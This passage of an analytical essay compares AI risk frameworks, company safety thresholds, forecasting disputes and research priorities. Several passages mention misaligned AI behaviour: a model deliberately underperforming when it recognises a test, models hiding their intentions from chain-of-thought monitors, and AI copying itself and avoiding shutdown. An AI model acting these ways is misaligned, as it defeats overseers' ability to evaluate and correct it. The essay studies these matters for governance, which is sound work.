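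| Document | What the organisation does | Who first decides what risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Maps and measures risks, then ranks them | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Sets criteria for acceptable risk, then assesses and treats risks | The organisation |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them and judges what remains | The provider, subject to regulators |
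| EU code, frontier models | Defines levels of danger, tests the model and compares the results | The company, which must justify its choice to the AI Office |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and assesses models against them | The developer |

A crosswalk could match all five rows, since each involves finding risks, judging them and acting on the serious ones. This is real agreement about method. A company that already keeps records for ISO/IEC 42001 will find it easier to comply with the AI Act, and an auditor trained on one system will recognise much of the other.

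But the last column shows why matching doesn't establish agreement on thresholds. Suppose two companies sell software for screening job applicants. One allows the error rates for men and women to differ by at most 2 percentage points, and the other allows 10. Both write down a criterion, test against it, record the results and review them every year. They would match on every line of a crosswalk, and both could be certified, even though one allows a gap five times as large. NIST's framework explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

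The documents also differ on whose risks count. The AI Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights. A management standard also has to serve the organisation using it, so a company could assess lawsuits, lost customers and failed products alongside injuries. ISO/IEC 42001 partly deals with this by requiring a separate assessment of how a system could affect individuals and society. Even so, two risk assessments may not cover harm to the same people.

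It may be reasonable to standardise the process before setting numerical limits. An acceptable error rate for a film recommendation would be intolerable for a cancer test, so a single limit for all AI systems would make little sense. This objection is weaker for narrower groups of products. Regulators set numerical limits for pollutants and workers' radiation exposure, and they could do the same for some AI systems once the measurements are reliable enough.

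### Delays and disputes over the European standards

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their committee had to reach a consensus on how to turn broad legal duties into requirements that an auditor can check, in a field where many of the methods are new. Existing international standards could not simply replace the missing ones, because they were not written to protect the fundamental rights that the AI Act covers.

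In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish their standards faster, including letting some skip the final formal vote. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies had complained that they could not prepare for unfinished requirements. Civil-rights groups objected that people would have to wait longer for protection.

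People also disagree about who should write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. It is useful to have engineers who know what is technically possible, but how much discrimination a system may leave uncorrected is partly a political question, and a private committee is an odd place to settle it. Taking part also takes time and travel money, which large companies can spare more easily than charities.

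The delay affected the two communities' concerns unequally. The AI Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, which deal mainly with the dangers safety researchers study, began to apply in August 2025. Many of the protections against biased hiring, lending and policing software were still delayed because the standards were not ready. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring, which address some of the ethics researchers' concerns, had applied since February 2025.

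### When government institutes test the same model

Joint tests can show whether institutes that agree on a method also get the same results. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The trial covered the model's academic knowledge, its answers in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results.

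Suppose an attack on a model succeeds in 20% of independent attempts. An institute that tries once has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, while one that tries ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Both could report their figure as the attack's "success rate". Institutes therefore have to agree on the number of attempts, the wording of the instructions, the tools available to the model and how they mark its answers before they can compare results.

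Later exercises covered AI agents, which are harder to test because they can go wrong at any step. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work, and checked whether they leaked sensitive data. Some agents finished a task correctly but still mishandled the data. An institute would have passed these agents if it had marked only the final result instead of reading the whole record.

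The test's subject, data leaks, is also evidence of some overlap between safety and ethics. Ethics researchers have studied leaks as a privacy problem for years, and here the Singaporean and Korean safety institutes treated them as a test of whether agents are safe. But the institutes designed the exercise together, so their agreement on the method is not independent evidence that it is the right one.

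Published accounts of joint tests cover differences in method more than disagreements over whether a model was safe enough to release, partly because the institutes mostly test and advise. They can agree on how often an agent leaks data without deciding what rate is acceptable.

### New names in London and Washington

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

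The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to work with companies on voluntary standards, test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

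The British and American institutes tested for biological and cyber risks before they were renamed in 2025 and continued to do so afterwards. The British institute also still studies loss of control. The two governments remained close on these subjects, even though the US government had become much more hostile to regulation.

They also both moved away from AI ethics. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations around the world had matched their own standards to that framework, so a change of political priorities in Washington could alter the list of risks many of them use.

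## Do AI companies commit to the same thresholds and safeguards?

The EU, California and New York all leave developers of frontier models to choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers set these thresholds mainly in their frontier safety frameworks.

### From three policies to twelve

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI (2023) followed in December and Google DeepMind (2024) in May 2024. That month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. They promised to publish a framework and to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. Four more companies signed later.

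Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, names six signatories that had not, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published.

The companies did not develop their similar policies independently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, METR's comparison, and reports by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that published its own account of the frameworks' common elements in 2024. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it draws on METR's original proposal and takes feedback from the Forum where appropriate. Governments also influence the policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian,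 New York and European rules, which now give companies a legal reason to write such frameworks.

### The common template

Most frameworks are a series of conditional promises. The company names a threat, such as biological weapons, and describes how capable a model would have to be to make that threat much worse. It tests its models for that ability. It promises to give any model that has it stronger protection against theft and misuse, and to stop if the protection isn't ready. It also says who will check that it does all this.

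METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on models in use | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A timetable for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

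Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, and Cohere also had no conditions for halting development or deployment.

When METR compared the first three policies in August 2024, all had thresholds and conditions for halting. The template has since spread to more companies but lost some of its most demanding parts.

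The elements every company includes are also the easiest to promise. METR counts an intention to set up internal or external oversight as accountability, so the twelve companies could mean quite different things by it. SaferAI looked for specific arrangements, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

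Conditions for halting can be equally loose. SaferAI found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and often don't specify who makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's 2025 policy is better structured than the previous one but not much of a commitment, because the policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

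The companies agree more closely about which dangers to name. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malicious software. Six cover AI that automates AI research. Only Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies name unlawful discrimination. Cohere explicitly excludes AI that copies itself, arguing that research on this danger often lacks clear theories of how it would cause harm.

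These documents are mostly about safety and cover little of what concerns AI ethics researchers. They rarely set a threshold for discrimination at which the company promises to stop. The companies may still address such concerns elsewhere, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic both say that they handle other risks under separate policies.

### What counts as too dangerous

The three companies that started the practice have the most detailed thresholds. The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1, April 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025).

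| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws. Critical: does the same to hardened critical systems without human help | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | High: meaningfully helps people with basic relevant training | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
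| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Replaces the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | No separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the rate of progress | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has substantially accelerated progress, or could replace any of the company's teams working on AI capabilities |

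The companies differ most on cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that AI-assisted cyberattacks could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was not yet clear. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the category without defining a threshold.

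The gap remains in later versions. Anthropic's July policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks. In April, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and applied them only to weapons of mass destruction and models that might evade human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to show how the company meets legal requirements, repeats the company's two cyber thresholds almost word for word.

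Anthropic does have a separate document on how it complies with California's law, which covers some cyberattacks. But its main safety policy doesn't specify which hacking abilities would make the company add safeguards.

Anthropic made its threshold for novel weapons more precise in May 2026, after conceding that the earlier wording, read literally, already applied to many models. The new version applies to a model that could replace one of the world's few leading specialists, a group of perhaps a few hundred people. This is closer to OpenAI's "Critical" level, but OpenAI's level involves an expert helped by a model, while Anthropic's involves a capable team without such a specialist.

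The law has produced some agreement on which dangers companies list, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind evidently aren't sure how to measure one of them, manipulation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the four that the EU code requires, including manipulation and loss of control. But it sets no levels of danger for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks companies can handle better by monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation but calls it exploratory.

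### Turning different thresholds into expected harm

To compare the companies' thresholds by expected harm, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* breaks the harm into three factors:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that a model adds is the total with the model minus the total without it, summed over the different kinds of attack.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into mid-sized companies. If 10% succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. Then a developer builds a model that can carry out the whole attack by itself. Criminals now make 2,000 attempts a year and 15% succeed, so the model has raised the expected harm by $200 million, to $300 million a year.

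Company A has promised extra safeguards for any model that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Company B has promised them for any model that adds at least $1 billion of expected harm a year. The model crosses A's threshold but not B's. If criminals instead used it for 10,000 attempts a year, it would add $1.4 billion of expected harm and cross both thresholds with no change in its abilities.

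A threshold based on ability is easier to apply, because a company can test an ability in a laboratory before release but has to guess how many criminals will use a model. However, an ability may cause little damage if few people want to use it or if defenders can easily stop it. Google DeepMind's approach takes account of this, but its framework doesn't put a number on "severe scale", so an outsider can't do the calculation for its real threshold.

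Two models released in April 2026 show the practical difference. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High", added safeguards, and set up a restricted-access programme. Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of "High", but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

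The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) nevertheless lists Anthropic's Mythos among the systems that their developers considered too consequential to release without strong restrictions. The two companies therefore behaved more similarly than their policies suggest. But Anthropic's policy gave outsiders no way to predict the restrictions, or to object if the company had decided against them.

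### A common minimum for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that a common minimum is workable for cyberattacks. It proposes that every company add safeguards once a model can complete the simulated network attack at all, which no model had done before 2026. An outside tester could run the same exercise on every company's models. The companies would have to agree on how much computing each attempt may use, because models succeed more often with more. Each company could still set stricter thresholds.

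The proposed rule is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, but a statistical flaw allows it. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, and with the type of interval it specifies, a single success in any number of attempts is enough. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would cross the threshold in about 40% of ten-attempt tests. Testers could fix this by requiring the lower end to exceed a small positive figure, though they would then have to agree on the figure.

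The paper also estimates that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cybercrime, nearly three-quarters of it from common crimes such as phishing. This estimate deserves little confidence because the paper sets most of the inputs itself and assumes that AI would not help defenders at all. The paper's comparison with the $1 billion of damage that counts as a catastrophe under the state laws is also loose, since the laws refer to a single incident and the estimate is an annual total.

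Still, the estimate for public access would have to be almost 70 times too high for the true figure to be below $1 billion. The estimate also suggests that, for restricted access to get below $1 billion, vetting and monitoring would have to cut criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Nobody has shown that any company's controls do that. Two companies could both promise "trusted access" but let in very different numbers of criminals.

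Even this common minimum covers only OpenAI's lower threshold. Its "Critical" level has no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

### Too little evidence for biological weapons

The companies' wording is most similar for known biological weapons, but the paper finds that a common numerical threshold isn't yet possible. Estimates for cybercrime can be compared with records of attacks, losses and successful break-ins, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to compare an estimate with.

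The paper divides an attack into stages, from planning to release, and multiplies the chances of completing each one. Some stages depend mainly on information, which AI can supply. Others depend on materials, equipment or practical skill, and the paper argues that these limit what a model can add. Suppose a team has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing all the later stages. If a model raises the team's chance of planning the attack successfully from 20% to 80%, the chance of the whole attack succeeding rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 12,500.

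The attack is still very unlikely, but the expected harm has quadrupled. Gains at the information stages raise the overall chance of success unless the team was already almost certain to get through those stages without the model, so the paper goes too far when it says they leave that chance unchanged. It also warns that laboratory automation and biological design tools are making the practical stages easier.

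Existing tests can't establish how much models help. Written questions about the early stages are now too easy to distinguish between models. The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's trials, in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well on laboratory protocols as people without a model, and people using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as well. Anthropic had set a warning level of 2 in advance. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, Anthropic gave no margins of error, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. No other company can repeat the trials exactly, so companies in this area agree more on how to word their thresholds than on how to measure whether a model has reached them.

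### A speed limit for automated AI research

For automated AI research, the paper measures the speed of AI progress rather than estimating harm, because nobody knows how to quantify the consequences of much faster progress. All three companies' thresholds mention acceleration, and the paper proposes a common version in which a model crosses the threshold if AI progress runs at five times its earlier rate for at least three months.

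The figure comes from comparing OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the usual rate for a year, which adds 12 months' worth of progress. OpenAI's is five times the usual rate for "several months". If that means three months, it adds four months' worth of progress in each, which also comes to 12. Google DeepMind's threshold is also consistent with the figure, but only because "substantially accelerating" could mean almost any rate.

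The paper measures the rate of progress by combining many benchmarks into one score and dividing the improvement between two models by the time between them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later, a rate of about 44 points a year. The baseline, from two earlier Anthropic models, is about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

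The same result looks different under Anthropic's own policy, which refers to a doubling. Progress had more than doubled, but only for a few months, and Anthropic also requires it to be plausible that AI caused much of the acceleration. A model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and stay below the common one. A minimum standard can reasonably allow this, but the three companies would not necessarily react to the same event.

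The match between Anthropic and OpenAI may also be out of date, because the paper used version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 requires progress to be twice the expected rate and also twice the fastest sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed significantly. If that fastest rate was one and a half times the trend, progress would have to run at three times the trend. Over a year, this would bring 24 extra months of progress, compared with 12 under version 3.2.

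### Safeguards, and what competitors do

Companies whose models cross similar thresholds aren't committed to the same safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that level. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not meet the new requirements.

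Google DeepMind's framework would have required less at that stage. For cyberattacks and weapons, it requires adequate protection of the model's weights, but it requires safeguards against misuse only when the company releases the model to outsiders. The company reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by employees. For models that might escape human control or automate AI research, the framework extends safeguards to high-risk internal uses.

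The companies agree more closely on protecting model weights from theft. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to the research organisation RAND's scale of security levels. For a model that could automate AI research completely, both recommend roughly level 4, which would be costly. But neither will guarantee this level of security unless others join in. Google DeepMind says that the field as a whole must take it on, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone.

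All three companies now take competitors into account in some way. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may judge that releasing its own adds little risk. OpenAI's policy has a similar idea of "marginal risk". Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, pausing if necessary, whatever other companies did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for everyone.

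This meets Knill's definition of convergence better than most of the evidence from the frameworks, because Anthropic's position had differed from the others' and then moved towards theirs. The companies argue, reasonably, that a careful developer that stops may leave the market to careless ones. But if each company measures its safeguards against the others', any company can use another's weaker standard to justify lowering its own. SaferAI warns that this could weaken standards across the industry.

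The companies still differ in how far they take the argument. If Anthropic relies heavily on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must both approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its rivals and can't make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

### Scoring the frameworks

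SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. It took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary.

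The *AI Safety Index* from July 2026 covers nine companies. Seven experts graded them from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. These are the results for the companies that SaferAI scored:

| Company | SaferAI score | Index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
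| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |

Judging by SaferAI's scores, companies fill in the same template very differently. SaferAI calculates that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where copying would bring a company to 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could therefore agree on much more than they do without inventing new provisions. They have less to copy on risk analysis, where the best provisions combined would score only 39% and every company scores below 25% for stating how much risk it will accept.

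One objection is that the standard is unfair to a young industry, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI accepts that its criteria are aspirational. The objection matters if someone treats a score of 34% as a failing grade, but it matters much less when comparing the companies with one another.

A more serious problem is that SaferAI scored companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. It acknowledges that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results xAI had promised in its framework. SaferAI also gave firm promises more credit than hedged ones, so a company that admits it might not pause can score lower than one that promises to pause and doesn't. And it gave a company credit for having a threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's almost identical scores therefore don't show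 whether they would restrict the same model.

The ranking also depends on the choice of evidence. SaferAI puts Meta just above Google DeepMind, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it counted research and other practices as well as the framework. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which it ranked third. Its scores predate Anthropic's 2026 policy.

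The Index has different weaknesses. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the published grade is an average, so readers can't tell whether reviewers disagreed sharply about a company. Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) each received a D− for frameworks despite having published none, largely because the reviewers took Chinese regulation into account. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. A company's overall grade, but not its grade for frameworks, also depends partly on whether it answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that takes catastrophic risk seriously would still lose credit for opposing a ban.

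SaferAI and the Index both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but their rankings are not fully independent. The Index took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI had collected, so if SaferAI's idea of a good framework is mistaken, the Index probably repeats the mistake.

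## Do researchers favour the same remedies even when they disagree about the danger?

Companies set different thresholds partly because nobody knows how large the danger is, and outside experts disagree about it even more widely. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tested whether long discussion would bring the experts' estimates closer together.

### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

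In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament and found large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. It ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why the two groups disagreed about AI, and published the full report as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. Eleven were specialists "concerned" about AI, and the other 11 were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, both groups read the same background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

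At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. A lack of contact between the groups therefore can't explain most of their disagreement. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version, includes "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle.

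The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

To see why even a good crux might do so little, suppose someone thinks a worrying test result has probability q. Their estimate today has to be the average of the estimates they would hold after each result:

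P = q × P(after a worrying result) + (1 − q) × P(after a reassuring one)

In an invented example, a concerned person puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%. The concerned person thinks a worrying result and a reassuring one are equally likely, and would move to 22% or 18%. The sceptic gives the worrying result a 10% chance, and would move to 0.66% or 0.06%. If the result is worrying, the gap grows from 19.9 to 21.3 percentage points, but the ratio between the estimates falls from about 167 to 33 because the sceptic's estimate has risen more than fivefold. Whether the two have converged depends on the measure, and I know of no reason to think that percentage points are always the right one.

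The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These forecasts covered a broader set of outcomes, including major falls in population and very low well-being. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm might come and whether it would amount to a catastrophe.

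Superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to be cautious about the sceptics' figure. In 2025, the institute checked the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI won gold that summer. But participants who had forecast the short term well did not hold systematically different views about extinction, so the result doesn't show which group is right about that risk.

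### What larger surveys add

These groups disagree less about timing than about risk. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The 2023 participants were different people, so the figures don't show that anyone changed their mind.

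Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also asked about remedies in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in a 2016 survey. Evidently, many researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely still want more work on preventing it.

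This is some of the better evidence of convergence on a remedy, because it compares two dates. But the survey defined safety research broadly, as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction could both want more of it. The researchers also split almost evenly on the pace of AI progress, a more demanding question. About 35% thought slower progress would be better for humanity, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% preferred the current speed.

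### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorised agreements" for cases in which judges or citizens support the same measure without agreeing on why. For example, two people can support a law protecting an endangered species even if one believes people have duties to nature and the other thinks the species might yield a medicine.

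Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021, focusing on researchers who emphasise near-term concerns and those who emphasise long-term ones. They thought that people might be exaggerating the divide, but argued that even if it is real, both groups want responsible AI policy and can cooperate on selected projects while keeping their own views.

Groups can act faster if they agree on a remedy without first agreeing on the danger. A legislature, for example, can require companies to report accidents without deciding how likely AI is to destroy humanity. But this kind of agreement is harder to maintain when someone has to fill in the details. Suppose two groups persuade a government to fund independent audits of AI models, one because it fears discrimination and the other because it fears biological weapons. If the auditors have 100 days, the groups have to decide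 how to divide them, and that decision depends on the reasons they had set aside. New evidence can also split the groups, because a finding that reassures one may not address the other's concern.

### Three texts from opposing camps

Several recent texts fit Sunstein's description. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did. Members of both teams later co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

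The Future of Life Institute organised the other two texts, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026.

| | Common Ground | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supports it | Two teams of AI researchers and forecasters | Computer scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, with public figures from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry | Former officials, religious leaders and campaigners, including Bannon and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden |
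| Shared measures | Transparency, audits, incident reporting, governments able to follow AI progress | No superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" | The same condition for superintelligence, plus off-switches and legal liability |
| Reasons that differ | Early warning of runaway AI progress, or better evidence about a slow change | Extinction, unemployment, lost liberty, national security | Loss of control, concentrated power, damage to family and community life |

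*Common Ground* is the most informative of the three because its writers had argued against each other in detail. They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that companies should not put AI in charge of critical systems. They also agree that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. So they disagree mainly about whether it will arrive soon, which evidence can settle.

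They agree more about gathering information than about acting on it. *AI as Normal Technology* favours societal resilience and opposes attempts to keep powerful models in few hands. If mandatory reports showed that AI had doubled the speed of a company's research, Kokotajlo might want the government to intervene, while Narayanan might want to know whether anything outside the laboratory had changed.

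The superintelligence statement calls for much more, but signing it requires a bigger sacrifice from some people than from others. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible gives up nothing by supporting a ban, while a company trying to build it would give up its main goal. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, but they had not signed the new statement when it came out. The new statement's two conditions are also open to interpretation. Supporters could disagree about how many scientists make a consensus, and one who objects to superintelligence on religious grounds might not accept it even if every scientist thought it safe.

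The Pro-Human AI Declaration covers more of the concerns of AI ethics, since it includes demands about liability and concentrated power. But many of its supporters don't study AI, so it is better evidence of a political coalition than of agreement among researchers.

### Which research specialists would fund

Specialists agree more easily that safety research is needed than on which projects should come first. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 research areas for importance and for tractability, or how likely extra work is to produce results. Tests for dangerous abilities, tests for deception, and monitoring of AI agents were among the areas that scored well. The 2026 Singapore Consensus emphasises much the same subjects.

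All but one of the specialists considered at least one of the 105 areas both important and tractable. This is encouraging for the field but is little evidence of agreement, because each of those 52 specialists could have had a different area in mind.

The ranking is also less precise than it looks. Suppose eight specialists rate each of two areas on a five-point scale, and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of each average is 1/√8, or about 0.35 points, and the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.5. One area could score half a point higher than another by chance. A funder could reasonably use such a survey to separate the top of the list from the bottom, but not the fifth area from the fifteenth.

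### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Rival companies have agreed more specifically on one technique, chain-of-thought monitoring. A developer can have another AI read the reasoning a model writes out and flag problems, such as a plan to cheat on a test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for preserving this ability. Its roughly 40 authors came from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute.

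They argue that models need written steps as a working memory for some hard tasks, so a model planning something complicated and harmful might have to write the plan down. But they call the opportunity fragile, because several ordinary changes could end it:

- More training that rewards only correct answers might turn the steps into a shorthand that people can't follow.
- If developers penalise steps that look bad, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them.
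- New designs might let models reason entirely in numbers, without writing anything.

The paper recommends that developers measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. People can support this without agreeing about AI takeover, since readable reasoning also helps developers find ordinary mistakes. But following the recommendation could put a company at a disadvantage if a competitor finds that unreadable reasoning makes its models much cheaper or more capable. The recommendation doesn't specify how much performance a company should sacrifice in that case.

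The agreement is also almost entirely within AI safety, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the technique only in safety papers.

### Interpretability loses some of its ambition

Researchers also change their minds about methods. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had found complete explanations difficult, but was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

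Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two competing companies have abandoned much the same ambition, which suggests that the difficulty is real and not the result of one team's poor choices. But their conclusions are not fully independent, because the teams read each other's work and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, used to work at Anthropic.

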